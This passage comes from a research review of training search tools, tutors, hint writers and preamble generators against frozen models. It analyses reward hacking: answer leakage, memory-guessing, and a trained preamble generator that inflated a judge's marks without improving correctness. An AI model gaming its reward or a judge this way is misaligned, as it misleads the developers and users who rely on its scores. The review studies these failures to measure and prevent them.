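Generation accuracy, by contrast, can be too lenient. A reply can pass by listing many answers, and more documents supply more candidates to list. The judge is given the reply and the correct answers but not the question. For the Claude 3 Haiku results, the same model was also the judge. With ordinary retrieval, about a fifth of the replies that passed generation accuracy were also exact matches. If that share had held for s3, exact match would have risen to about 12. The extra documents may just have made the replies wordier,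 or some of the gain may consist of replies that only a lenient scorer would accept. The averages fit both explanations. With the two Qwen generators, exact match did rise, by 3.8 and 1.3 points.

Jiang, Xu and colleagues checked their scorer, generation accuracy, by having three students mark 1,000 replies. Generation accuracy accepted 96.4% of the replies the students considered correct, while exact match accepted 15.8%. This is good evidence that exact match misses most correct replies, but it doesn't show that generation accuracy rejects wrong ones, and accepting those would inflate a score. The students' instructions also counted a reply as correct if it contained the key information in the reference answer, so their marking may have been lenient in some of the same ways.

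In a later test by another group, s3 scored far below ordinary retrieval on exact match. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, reported 14.0 for s3 against 30.3 with Qwen2.5-7B, and 21.4 against 30.7 with Qwen3-8B. But the baseline also differed between the two studies. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, ordinary retrieval with Qwen2.5-7B scored 5.8 in the original study and 36.9 in this one. That 31-point difference probably comes from how each team asked for the answer, and it is larger than any effect attributed to s3. Because s3's reward never favoured bare answers, its low scores in the later test may mostly reflect their absence.

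The choice of scorer affects training as well as testing. When Jiang, Xu and colleagues trained a searcher with exact match as the reward, it averaged 50.5 with Claude 3 Haiku, slightly worse than ordinary retrieval. Exact match rejects most correct replies, which presumably leaves the searcher little to learn from. Using only the judging model as the reward gave an average of 59.6, a little better than the combined scorer, but cost too much to run at scale.

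The medical results help show whether s3 learned to handle only the kind of trivia it trained on. Claude 3 Haiku answered five sets of medical questions, and none of s3's training data was medical. Most of these questions are multiple-choice, where the text match can accept wrong options, so only the judge marked them. With Wikipedia as the library, Claude 3 Haiku averaged 65.3 without documents, 65.1 with ordinary retrieval and 68.3 with s3. When the team added medical abstracts and textbooks, the average rose to 74.6 with ordinary retrieval and 76.6 with s3.

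In their survey, Jiang, Lin and colleagues compare that 76.6 with 71.8 for Search-R1's documents and conclude that tools trained this way learn more general search skills. Ordinary retrieval is a better baseline for measuring what training added, and the gain over it is 2.0 points. Most of the improvement over answering without documents came from the better library. On one of the five sets, MMLU-Med, s3 did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval with both libraries (76.0 against 77.9 with Wikipedia). Its training could not penalize that kind of harm, though a difference this small could also be due to chance.

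### QAgent and the searcher that learned to read

In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a searcher to answer questions itself before they introduced a frozen generator. The searcher, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, makes a plan, sends up to three queries at once, reflects on the results, and repeats these steps until it can answer. In the first stage of training, it earned a reward when its answer was an exact match in the right format.

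A model can raise that reward either by finding better documents or by making better use of the documents it has. A developer who wants a search component for other models needs only the first skill. Jiang, Shen and colleagues tracked both skills through a training run of Search-R1. Both improved early on, but later gains in reward came mainly from better use of the documents. The team writes that such improvement "can become a form of reward hacking".

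The evidence for this is fairly thin because it comes from a single run of a different system. The team also gave models from different stages of QAgent's training the same single document and compared their answers. The model from the first stage did best, which confirms that this stage teaches reading. Better reading counts as metric inflation here only because the developers planned to discard the answers and keep the documents. It would not be a hack in a model meant to answer questions itself.

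Other groups have found related weaknesses in searchers trained on answers alone. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, took the search histories of trained models and asked an untrained model to write the next query at each step. Its queries found 41.73% of the supporting documents, while those of a model trained with Search-R1's method found 37.23%. Two of the other three training methods also lowered this figure, but the third, GiGPO, raised it by almost ten points. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, found that a 3-billion-parameter agent rewarded only for exact-match answers skipped the search, repeated a query or sent a broken one in 23% of its runs. Rewarding it first for retrieval and then for answers cut this to 7%.

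If a search model has mainly learned to read documents rather than find them, its advantage should shrink when another model does the reading. This is roughly what happened to Search-R1 in the QAgent team's reproduction. Search-R1's own answers scored 28.91 on average across five test sets. When a frozen 3-billion-parameter model answered from the documents Search-R1 had found, the score was 24.64, barely above the 23.88 for ordinary retrieval. However, in the s3 team's tests, a larger version of Search-R1 found documents that improved a frozen generator's accuracy by 5.5 points over ordinary retrieval. The two teams used different models, search engines, numbers of documents and scorers, so it is unclear how general the weakness is.

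QAgent's second stage hands the answering to a frozen generator. If $K$ is the set of passages the searcher has retrieved, $\tau$ the full record of its work and $a$ the correct answer, the reward becomes

$$R(\tau) = \text{EM}(a, G(q, K)) + 0.5 \cdot \text{Hit}(\tau, a).$$

EM here is a looser form of exact match that counts a reply as correct if it contains the correct answer. Hit is 1 if the correct answer appears anywhere in the record. The table gives QAgent's results as a submodule, where a frozen generator answers from QAgent's passages. Each cell shows average EM, then F1, which measures word overlap between the reply and the correct answer, so padding lowers it.

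| Training of the searcher | 3B generator answers | 7B generator answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.82 / 27.40 | 26.95 / 30.59 |
| First stage only | 26.63 / 28.98 | 29.82 / 33.17 |
| Both stages, 3B supervisor | 29.23 / 30.96 | 31.94 / 34.52 |
| Both stages, 7B supervisor | 27.12 / 29.38 | 30.24 / 33.78 |

With the 3B supervisor, the second stage added 2.6 points on the looser match and 2.0 on F1 when the 3B generator answered. The gain was smaller on F1, which penalizes padding, but it did not disappear, so this result is more reassuring than the Claude 3 Haiku result for s3. QAgent's own ability to use a given document fell after the second stage, as one would expect if training had stopped rewarding it. The first-stage searcher had 1,120 training steps and the final one had 1,400, so some of the difference between them could come from the 280 extra steps rather than the new reward.

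In their survey, Jiang, Lin and colleagues write that QAgent's first stage led the agent to prefer "shallow, easily copyable evidence" to informative documents, and that a stronger frozen generator corrected this. The original study supports neither claim. It reported a shift from finding information to using it, which is a different fault from choosing shallow documents. The supervisor in its main results was a frozen 3B model, the same size as the searcher. The survey also omits the Hit term from its formula for the second stage, which makes the reward look simpler than it was.

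### What the second stage leaves open

The Hit term gives half a point if the answer appears in a plan, a query, a reflection or any retrieved passage. For the question about the Earthship film, where the correct answer is 2007, a passage about an unrelated event in 2007 would earn the half point. So would a guess of 2007 in the searcher's own notes, which the generator never reads.

QAgent's searcher, like the tax advisor, learns by GRPO. It makes five attempts at each question, and the algorithm divides the differences in reward by their spread. If the frozen generator fails all five times but one attempt mentions the answer somewhere, the algorithm reinforces that attempt as strongly as if it alone had led to a correct reply, even though it earns half a point instead of a whole one. On questions too hard for the generator, Hit can therefore be the only reward the searcher learns from.

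Wang, Wei and colleagues based a model's reward entirely on such a match, training it to retrieve text containing the correct answer without rewarding its replies. The retrieval score kept climbing, but the accuracy of the replies peaked after about 50 steps and then dropped abruptly. They interpret this as exploitation of the retrieval reward. The model may also have become worse at answering because that stage didn't reward its answers, so the drop doesn't prove that the documents got worse. When they gave equal weight to retrieval and to correct answers, which is closer to QAgent's reward, average accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 33.6% for Search-R1. A mixed reward can therefore help even though part of it can be exploited. Jiang, Shen and colleagues tried adding a different term, which rewarded variety among the retrieved passages. Every version they tried led to severe reward hacking,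 to which they link a tendency to accumulate irrelevant passages.

The 7B supervisor produced steadier training and higher rewards than the 3B one, but a worse searcher. With the 7B supervisor, the second stage added only about half a point to the first on the looser match, whichever generator answered. The searcher trained with the 3B supervisor did better on average even when the 7B model answered (31.94 against 30.24), so matching the supervisor to the model that people will use didn't help here.

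Jiang, Shen and colleagues attribute the higher rewards to the larger model's greater knowledge. They also suggest that if a small model can answer correctly, the retrieved information must have been sufficient. Plausibly, the 7B model more often answered from memory, and the searcher got credit for documents that contributed nothing. Without any documents, the 7B model scored 20.79 and the 3B model 16.95. The team offers a second explanation, that the smaller model's instability kept the searcher from fitting it too closely. This is one comparison between two models, and the differences are modest, but it is a clear case of a higher training reward going with a less useful tool.

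A model can get a lot of reward by answering from memory, without help from search. Zhao, Ding and colleagues checked 9,000 training questions against the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that s3 and QAgent also use, and found no supporting documents for 3,321 of them. During training, Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. It got 831 right on every attempt, so under GRPO it learned nothing from them. The other 866, about a tenth of the training set, did influence the model, and they may largely have rewarded lucky guesses from memory. Adding the missing documents improved results by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between training methods.

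Requiring a model to search does not solve this problem. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open models, a search agent at first received a bonus for correctly formatted answers, and it learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching. The developers removed the bonus and withheld positive rewards from any run with fewer than two successful tool calls. They acknowledge that an agent can still run searches, ignore the results and answer from memory, and they check for this by reading the records of its runs.

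Those agents wrote their own answers, but a frozen generator can also answer from memory. s3's filter removes questions that the generator gets right with ordinary retrieval, not those it would get right without any documents. A question the generator could answer alone may therefore stay in the training set because three misleading documents led to a wrong answer. The searcher can then earn the reward by returning harmless documents, even if they don't contain the answer. The user gets a right answer, but the searcher has learned to avoid misleading the generator, which doesn't help with questions the generator can't answer from memory.

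### Where the incentive goes

Freezing the generator removes the problem that worried the QAgent team. When another model does the reading, a searcher can't increase its reward by reading better, except for the half point it can earn by writing the answer in its notes. The results for both systems suggest that this leaves more of the training signal for search itself. However, the searcher now also loses reward when it finds the right document and the generator misreads it. Park and colleagues found that a searcher rewarded for correct answers improved its searching more slowly than one rewarded for finding sufficient evidence, although in their system the generator was learning too.

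The remaining incentive favors whatever suits one particular generator and scorer. That includes good evidence, but it might also include a document that helps the generator recall something it had already learned, or many documents that lead it to mention more names. Neither the s3 nor the QAgent study documents a searcher learning such a trick. Both show that the opportunity exists, and QAgent also shows that a more generous supervisor can raise the reward while the searcher gets worse.

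Both systems also limit how the searcher can exploit this opportunity. The s3 searcher chooses documents by number, and QAgent's generator receives only retrieved passages. Neither searcher can pass its own text to the generator, so the answer reaches the generator only if a document already contains it. An advisor that writes free text does not have this restriction.

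## Advice and hints that give away the answer

Answer leakage occurs when a tool's output states or encodes the answer, although the developer meant it to help the agent find the answer. A tool that writes free text can do this easily, and if training rewards the tool whenever the agent answers correctly, leakage is often the easiest way to earn reward. The agent can simply copy a stated answer, while it might misread good guidance or make an arithmetic mistake when following it.

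Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured this incentive. They trained a 7-billion-parameter tutor to help a frozen student model with maths problems. After a conversation of up to 16 turns, the student attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers. Trained on this reward alone, the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations about held-out problems, up from 29.3% before training. The student's success rate rose by 36.2 points over the conversation, compared with 11.3 with the untrained tutor. But a separate model that scores teaching quality, which was not used in the reward, rated the trained tutor well below the untrained one.

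The tutor could also help without leaking the answer. In another run, the team subtracted 1.5 from the reward whenever judging models flagged the tutor for leaking the answer or being unhelpful. Because the share of correct answers can't exceed 1, any flagged conversation scored below zero. The resulting tutor leaked in 5.4% of conversations and still raised the student's success rate by 21.2 points, almost twice the untrained tutor's gain.

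A tutor that gives away the answer defeats its own purpose, because a student who copies the answer hasn't learned to solve the problem. Giving away the answer is harder to judge in a tool for a working agent, because the agent's user may only want the right answer. In that case, it matters how the tool got the answer.

### Where the answer came from

Suppose an advisor tells the agent that a taxpayer's refund is $1,240, and this is correct.

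The advisor may know the refund amount because the developer included it in the advisor's input during training. The resulting score gain is metric inflation. In use, nobody knows the amount in advance, so the advisor can't pass it on and the gain disappears. Held-out questions expose the problem only if the developer also withholds their answers from the advisor. Otherwise the held-out score is just as high, and the loss appears later as a shift gap.

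Alternatively, the advisor may have worked out the refund itself. The user gets the right amount, and would for a new tax return too, so utility rises along with the score, which by that measure is not inflated. The objection is that the developer wanted to improve the agent's work but instead built a small model that does the task while a large model repeats its answers. If the agent only copies, the pair can do no better than the advisor alone, and a stronger agent that trusts the advisor's wrong answers could do worse than it would unaided.

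I would settle the dispute by asking what the developer claims. The developer can accurately say that the system calculates refunds correctly, but not that the advice helps the agent reason about tax. A developer can test the claim about reasoning by scoring the tool's own answers without the agent. If the tool does as well alone, the agent adds nothing to the score.

Finally, the advisor may point out a deduction that the agent overlooked and let the agent do the calculation, as an advisor should. But the line between guidance and a leak isn't sharp. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains a tutor under a rule against handing over the solution or making the remaining work trivial. By that standard, "subtract 3,200 from 4,440" is a leak even though it doesn't include the answer, 1,240.

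### Advisors that never see the answer

The advisors that Asawa and colleagues trained never see the correct answers. They could memorize some, since training repeated 75 tax questions 40 times and 200 translation examples 20 times, but the reported gains are on questions outside the training set, so memorized answers can't explain them. An advisor could still produce those gains by solving the task itself and putting the answer in its advice. The paper doesn't report how often the advice contains an answer or how well the advisors do alone, so there is only indirect evidence of whether this happens.

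Besides tax returns, the team tested advisors on translation and software repair. The translation task asks for English versions of sentences in Kalamang, a language with very little written material, given translations of similar fragments. The score, chrF, measures how closely the characters match a reference translation, and a human expert reaches 51.6. For software, a failed repair earns 0, and a successful one earns

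$$0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - \text{steps}}{40},$$

so the advisor gains by helping the agent finish sooner. An untrained advisor also saved steps, but the share of repairs that succeeded fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. Training brought it back to 61.2%.

| Task | Frozen model | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (chrF) | GPT-4o mini, used in training | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
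| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Software repair (average steps) | Gemini 2.5 Flash, used in training | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |

Leakage is most plausible in translation, because the advisor could translate the sentence and include the result in its advice. A small model can learn to translate fairly well: when the team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to translate directly, it scored 42.4. The three advised models started 13 points apart but ended up close together, between 45.1 and 47.8. This would happen if they were largely copying the same draft, but also if the advice supplied vocabulary that the weaker models lacked. Asawa and colleagues favour an explanation of the second kind, suggesting that GPT-5 gained little because it already knew most of what the advisor offered.

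The tax results suggest that the models did not merely copy the advisor's answers. If they had, two models with the same advisor should have scored about the same, but GPT-5.2 scored almost nine points higher than GPT-4.1 mini. This evidence is weak because there were so few test questions.

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a trained advisor gave GPT-4o mini no significant improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the advisor had nothing to teach a model already good at maths. The same result would be expected if the advisor had simply stated its own answers and was no better at maths than GPT-4o mini.

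The paper's examples of advice also include both guidance and ready-made answers. Before training, the advice on one software bug included a proposed fix in code. After training, the advice was to inspect a particular property, with a command to search for it, which is guidance. Another advisor had to learn each user's preferred review length. For a user who preferred ten words, the trained advisor asked for eight to ten and added a finished eleven-word review of *Frankenstein* that the agent could have submitted unchanged. Stating the length is legitimate, because the advisor's job was to learn it and the same user may well return, but the sample review does the agent's work. These are single examples, so they don't show how common either kind of advice is.

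### Teachers that see the solution

In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) deliberately gave the answer to the teacher model they were training. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model built at Sakana AI, reads a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation connecting the two. Other models then train on the explanations and face new problems without the teacher. Agents therefore don't consult the teacher as a tool, but its training has the same structure as training a tool for a frozen agent, because its reward comes from a frozen student model.

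Let $q$ be the question, $s$ the solution and $t$ the explanation. Let $\pi_s$ be the student's probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) and $\pi_\theta$ the teacher's. One part of the reward measures how likely the student finds the solution after reading the explanation:

$$r^{\text{SS}} = \text{avg}\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\} + \alpha \min\{\log \pi_s(s \mid t, q)\}.$$

The average and the minimum run over the solution's tokens, so one very unlikely token counts even in a long solution. By itself, this part encourages leakage, because an explanation that repeats the solution makes the solution very likely.

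The other part compares the two models' expectations at each token of the explanation:

$$r^{\text{KL}} = \text{avg}\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\} + \alpha \max\{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_s)\}.$$

The teacher's and student's probabilities both depend on the question and the explanation so far, but only the teacher's also depend on the solution. The full reward is $r^{\text{SS}} - \lambda r^{\text{KL}}$, with $\lambda = 3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$.

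Suppose the teacher is certain of the next token because it knows the solution. If the student gives that token a probability of one half, the divergence is about 0.7. If the student gives it one in a hundred, because the step makes sense only to someone who has seen the answer, the divergence is about 4.6. The teacher therefore loses reward for steps that the student wouldn't have predicted.

The maximum term is needed because a long explanation can dilute the average. In an explanation of 1,000 tokens, that one unexpected step adds only 0.0046 to the average but 0.046 through the maximum. When Cetin and colleagues removed the minimum and maximum terms, the teacher padded its explanations with repeated checks until they were almost twice as long as the DeepSeek-R1 reasoning used for comparison.

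Removing the KL part of the reward altogether led to explanations that leaked the solution outright. One problem asked how many sheets of paper a printer needs to print N pages double-sided. With the full reward, the explanation tried several small values of N and arrived at the formula, but without the KL part it copied the solution text. The table gives the average accuracy of 7-billion-parameter students on three maths and science benchmarks after training on different explanations.

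| Explanations used to train the student | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.2 |
| Teacher without the KL part | 34.1 |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum | 47.4 |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5 |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 46.6 |

This is unusually direct evidence that leakage can do harm. The teacher learned an easy way to earn its reward, and the students performed worse than if they had never trained on its explanations. The full reward seems to track usefulness much better. Cetin and colleagues ranked 16 explanations of every problem by this reward, trained a separate student on each rank, and found a correlation above 0.89 between rank and the student's performance.

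The KL part discourages the teacher from giving an answer before the reasoning has led to it. An answer at the end of a clear derivation gets little penalty, because the student already assigns it high probability. Computing the KL part requires the student's probabilities for a given text, which a developer can't get from a closed model that returns only text.

### Separating leaks from help

Researchers had to deal with leakage before anyone trained advisors in this way. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, studied models that explain their own outputs in words. A good explanation should help an observer predict the model's output, but it can do so just by naming the output. They used a second model as the observer and had it predict the output $\hat{y}$ from the input $x$ and explanation $\hat{e}$ together, from the input alone, and from the explanation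 alone. If the explanation alone was enough, they counted it as leaking. Their measure, LAS, is the explanation's benefit within each group, averaged over the two groups:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\big(\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, \hat{e}_i] - \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\big).$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 for a leaking explanation and 0 otherwise, $n_k$ is the size of the group, and each indicator is 1 if the observer predicts correctly from the information shown.

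On a set of common-sense questions, one model's explanations let the observer predict 92.3% of outputs, slightly more than the 90.1% for explanations written by people. The adjustment reversed the order, giving the model's explanations an LAS of −1.3 and the human explanations 14.7.

Human explanations leaked the answer too, about 85% of the time on those questions and 97% on a second dataset. Hase and colleagues therefore treat leakage as something to control for when measuring what else an explanation conveys, not as a fault. They also found that leakage predicted crowd workers' quality ratings better than the observer's overall accuracy did. A developer who asks people to rate hints may therefore favour the ones that give the answer away.

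The same split works for a hint writer if the correct answer replaces the model's output. In this invented example, an agent attempts 100 problems with and without hints, and a checker marks the hints that state the correct answer.

| Hints | Problems | Right without hint | Right with hint | Extra right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the answer | 25 | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| Don't state it | 75 | 25 | 35 | 10 |
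| All | 100 | 40 | 60 | 20 |

Half the gain comes from problems with a leaked answer. On the other 75 problems, the hints raise accuracy by 13 points, from 33% to 47%. LAS would weight the two groups equally, giving about 27 points, the average of 40 and 13. The overall gain is only 20 points, so LAS is a poor estimate of how much the tool adds overall.

The two groups also differ in difficulty: without hints, the agent solves 60% of the problems in the leaky group but only 33% of the rest. We would expect this if the hint writer worked out the answers itself, because it could include correct answers only for problems it could solve. Because of this difference in difficulty, we can't use the 13-point gain on clean hints to estimate how much clean hints would have helped on the leaky problems.

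A better test is to delete the answers from the 25 leaky hints and run the agent again. Suppose it now gets 19 right. Then four of the ten extra right answers came from the rest of the hint and six depended on the leak, so the hint writer's gain without leaks is 14 points. The other six count as inflation if the hint writer copied the answers from an answer key, because that gain will disappear in real use, but not if it solved the problems itself.

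### A hint writer with few leaks

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, audited a trained hint writer for leaks. The hint writer, a 7-billion-parameter model, proposes up to ten ideas for solving a maths problem, and a frozen 32-billion-parameter model divides 128 attempts among them. The test used 1,000 held-out problems that the larger model had failed 128 times in a row. In 128 new attempts per problem without hints, the larger model solved 19.0% of the problems at least once. It solved 28.9% with hints from the untrained writer and 39.2% with hints from the trained writer.

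A judging model then compared each hint with the correct answer. It flagged 0.44% of the hints, and 3% of the problems had at least one flagged hint. Even if all of those problems were solved only because of the leak, leaks would account for only 3 of the 20 points gained. If the judge missed three leaky problems for each one it caught, leaks would still explain no more than 12 points.

In another test, the team gave each problem the hints for a different problem, and the success rate fell to 23.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from hints that fitted the problem. This test can't rule out leakage by itself, since a leaked answer would also be useless on the wrong problem. Together with the audit, though, it is good evidence that the hints gave real guidance.

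It isn't clear why this hint writer leaked answers so rarely when the tutor rewarded for its student's success leaked them in nine conversations out of ten. The hint writer's instructions were not to solve the problem, and the problems were very hard. But an identical model that Labiad and colleagues trained to answer directly got 16.3% of the test problems right on the first attempt, so the hint writer could presumably have learned to solve some of them and pass on the answers.

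That comparison also shows why a tool that solves the task itself is hard to dismiss. With the trained hints, the larger model got only 2.2% right on a single attempt, though the test was somewhat unfair to it because the team chose problems it had failed. Still, a user with time for one attempt would have been much better off with the small model's answer than with its advice. The hints are more useful when the user has time for many attempts and can recognize a correct one, because the directly trained model reached only 24.7% over 128 attempts.

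The audit also defined leakage narrowly. The judge had to flag a hint that stated the final answer or an equivalent value, but not one that set up part of the solution. One problem asked for the generating function (a polynomial whose coefficients count possibilities) for sharing balls among five jugglers, and then for the number of ways to share 25 balls. A trained hint gave the polynomial for one juggler and the instruction to raise it to the fifth power. This answered the first part of the problem, but the agent still had to extract the final number, 926. Under the stricter rule in *The Assistance Dilemma*, the hint would be judged by how much work it left for the agent.

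### Reasoning with the answers removed

With longer texts, researchers can compare how much help a model gets before and after the answer appears. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave two small models progressively longer opening portions of the reasoning of 12 stronger ones. Their main measure, transfer utility, is the small models' average accuracy over all these portions. None of the stronger models was trained to help the small ones, so this isn't a study of reward hacking. But it has the same measurement problem, because a model that states the answer early will look very helpful.

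The answer appeared before the halfway point in 10% to 16% of correct reasoning texts, depending on the benchmark. The team recalculated transfer utility using only portions in which a detector had found no answer. Some of the results are below, with each model's rank among the 12 in brackets.

| Reasoning from | Benchmark | All portions | Answer-free portions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | MATH (competition maths) | 0.600 (1) | 0.431 (6) |
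| Kimi-K2-Thinking | GPQA (graduate science) | 0.671 (2) | 0.454 (9) |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | LSAT (law-school admission) | 0.565 (1) | 0.456 (4) |
| OpenReasoning-32B | MATH | 0.577 (2) | 0.580 (1) |
| QwQ-32B | MATH | 0.528 (4) | 0.554 (2) |

Kimi-K2's lead on MATH depended on portions that contained the answer. Most other models kept roughly the same rank on MATH and LSAT, but half of the 12 moved three or more places on GPQA. Leakage therefore distorted the comparison but did not fully explain it.

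Two of the scores in the table were higher with the answer-free portions. Seeing the answer shouldn't make a problem harder, so these portions must have differed in some other way, perhaps by coming from easier problems. The invented example had the same problem with difficulty. The detectors were also imperfect. On hand-labelled sentences from MATH, 92% of the detector's flags were right, but it missed about a quarter of the stated answers, so some "answer-free" portions probably still contained one.

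How much a leak matters also depends on what the agent is allowed to do after reading the text. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, ran a similar experiment on problems from AIME, a maths competition. They recorded the point in the text at which a weaker model first got each problem right. When the model had to answer immediately, 94.5% of these first successes came at or after the point where the text stated the answer. When it could continue reasoning, 88.1% came before that point. Some of those early successes can be explained without the text, since the weaker models could solve 16% to 46% of the problems unaided. But a developer who tests hints on an agent that must answer immediately could easily mistake useful guidance for a tool that works only by leaking answers.

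A yes-or-no check for the answer can also miss a partial leak. Cheng and colleagues included logic puzzles whose solutions have many parts, such as who lives in which house. Models that had to answer immediately often succeeded before the complete solution had appeared, which looks like reasoning, but by then the text already contained 83% of the parts on average. Models that could continue reasoning had seen only 38% at their first success.

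## Prompts and code that exploit the scorer

A tool can raise an agent's score without containing the answer to any task. If the scorer gives extra credit for some feature of the output, such as clear headings or a particular phrase, the tool only has to make the frozen agent produce more of it. The tool can do this without reading or changing the scorer, because training keeps the changes in the agent's writing that raise the score. The hypothetical tool that made an agent list every plausible answer worked this way.

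Prompts and code can exploit judging models in many ways because these models often reward text that only looks competent. In one case from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge described a software library's error handling as defensive and gave the library 4 out of 5, although the code silently discarded every error and contained production credentials.

When a judge simply accepts or rejects answers, a little algebra shows where a tool can find extra marks. Suppose the agent is right on a share $a$ of tasks, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Then

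$$\text{pass rate} = a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

A useful tool raises the pass rate by raising $a$, but a tool can also raise it by making wrong answers more likely to pass, which raises $f$. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this relation to show that the pass rate can exceed true accuracy by at most $1-a$. This limit is 5 percentage points for an agent that is right 95% of the time and 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

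### A preamble generator trained on a judge's marks

In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) deliberately built a tool that exploits a judge, to test how far such judges can be trusted. The tool is a small language model that writes a preamble, a set of instructions placed before the user's question. A frozen model reads the preamble and the question and writes an answer. A frozen judge, the 104-billion-parameter Command R+, reads the question and the answer but never the preamble. It writes a critique and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which is the small model's reward.

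Let $q$ be the question, $i$ a fixed instruction to the generator $\pi$, $p$ the preamble and $c$ the answer from the frozen agent $A$. The training objective given earlier then becomes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p \sim \pi(\cdot \mid i,q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c \sim A(\cdot \mid p,q)}\,[R(q,c)].$$

For each training question, the generator writes two preambles, $p$ and $p'$, and the agent answers once with each, giving $c$ and $c'$. Training then minimizes

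$$\mathcal{L} = \left(R(q,c) - R(q,c') - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(p \mid i,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p \mid i,q)} - \ln\frac{\pi(p' \mid i,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p' \mid i,q)}\right]\right)^2,$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the generator before training. The square bracket measures how far training has shifted the generator towards $p$ and away from $p'$. The loss is zero when that shift, multiplied by $\beta$, equals the difference in marks.

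A large $\beta$ keeps the generator close to its original behaviour. The team chose 0.03, which worked well on validation questions. At that value, the loss for a one-point difference reaches zero only when the shift is about 33, meaning the better preamble has become roughly 300 trillion times more likely relative to the worse one. Training stopped after 600 or 1,000 steps, so the generator may not have moved that far, but the regularizing term did little to limit the change.

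The team trained on a large mixed collection of questions and tested on MT-Bench, a separate set of 160 questions spread evenly over eight subjects. They compared the preambles with five existing attacks, all of which alter the agent's answer after it is written. The table shows the average marks from Command R+, including those for the two strongest existing attacks.

| Frozen model | Alone | With a polished second version | With a fixed phrase added | With trained preambles |
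|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.41 | 7.93 |
| Command R (35B) | 7.83 | 7.95 | 7.92 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.13 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

The preambles added 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16 points. The gain for Llama is barely distinguishable from zero, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.59.

For Command R7B, maths accounted for 60% of the overall improvement. Its average maths mark rose from 3.43 to 6.51, while its marks for writing and humanities hardly moved. Maths answers are either right or wrong, which makes the result easier to check. Across the three models, marks for maths and reasoning rose by an average of 1.1 points out of 10, but the share of correct final answers was 45.9% without the preambles and 44.2% with them.

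The judge had the correct answers to these questions. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3), which is 3. Command R7B answered 7 without a preamble and 10 with one, but the second answer had numbered headings that ended in a conclusion. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that better layout may explain the whole rise in marks. They didn't test layout separately, so something else in the answers may also have raised the marks.

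Most of the other subjects have no answer key, so the team asked people to rate Command R7B's answers on the same scale from 1 to 10, without telling them which answers were written with preambles. The average rating was 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them. A study of this size can't rule out a small real improvement, but the judge's scores had risen by 0.64. No measure independent of the judges showed a meaningful gain. Since none of the test questions came from the training set, nearly all of the 0.64-point increase is part of the scorer gap.

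The researchers set out to deceive the judge, so the result doesn't show how often a well-meaning developer would end up with such a tool. But neither their reward nor their instruction to the generator called for deception. The reward was the judge's mark for the answer, which is what a developer who wanted better answers would use. They told the generator to give general advice that would help a student get a high mark. They also forbade it to answer the question or hint at the answer, because it had tended to do so in early trials.

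Leaked answers can't explain the gain. In another version, the generator never saw the question and had to write advice for an unknown exam, yet its preambles still produced at least 73% of the original gain with every model. In a further version, the generator received no instruction at all and did almost as well. One of its preambles for Command R7B explained that the "v" in "v1" stands for "version". This suggests that good general advice doesn't explain the gain either.

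Reading the preambles would not reliably have exposed the problem. Those from the Command generators mostly resembled ordinary exam advice about structure and tone. The Llama generator's preambles repeated the same phrases, and when it had no question to work from, it produced long strings of letters. Random strings of the same length did not raise the marks, so the frozen model was responding to something specific in the trained generator's strings. Reading the answers would not have helped much either. Annotators who knew about the attacks flagged 14% of the answers written with preambles as manipulated, and 12% of the ordinary ones.

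### The gain follows the tool to other models

The preambles also raised the marks of models they were not trained with. Preambles trained with Command R7B as the answering model raised Llama's marks to 8.21, compared with 8.22 for preambles trained with Llama itself. All six such transfers among the three models raised the answering model's marks above what it received without a preamble, though preambles trained with Llama raised Command R7B's only from 7.29 to 7.40.

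Other judges agreed with Command R+ that the answers had improved. The table shows their marks for Command R7B.

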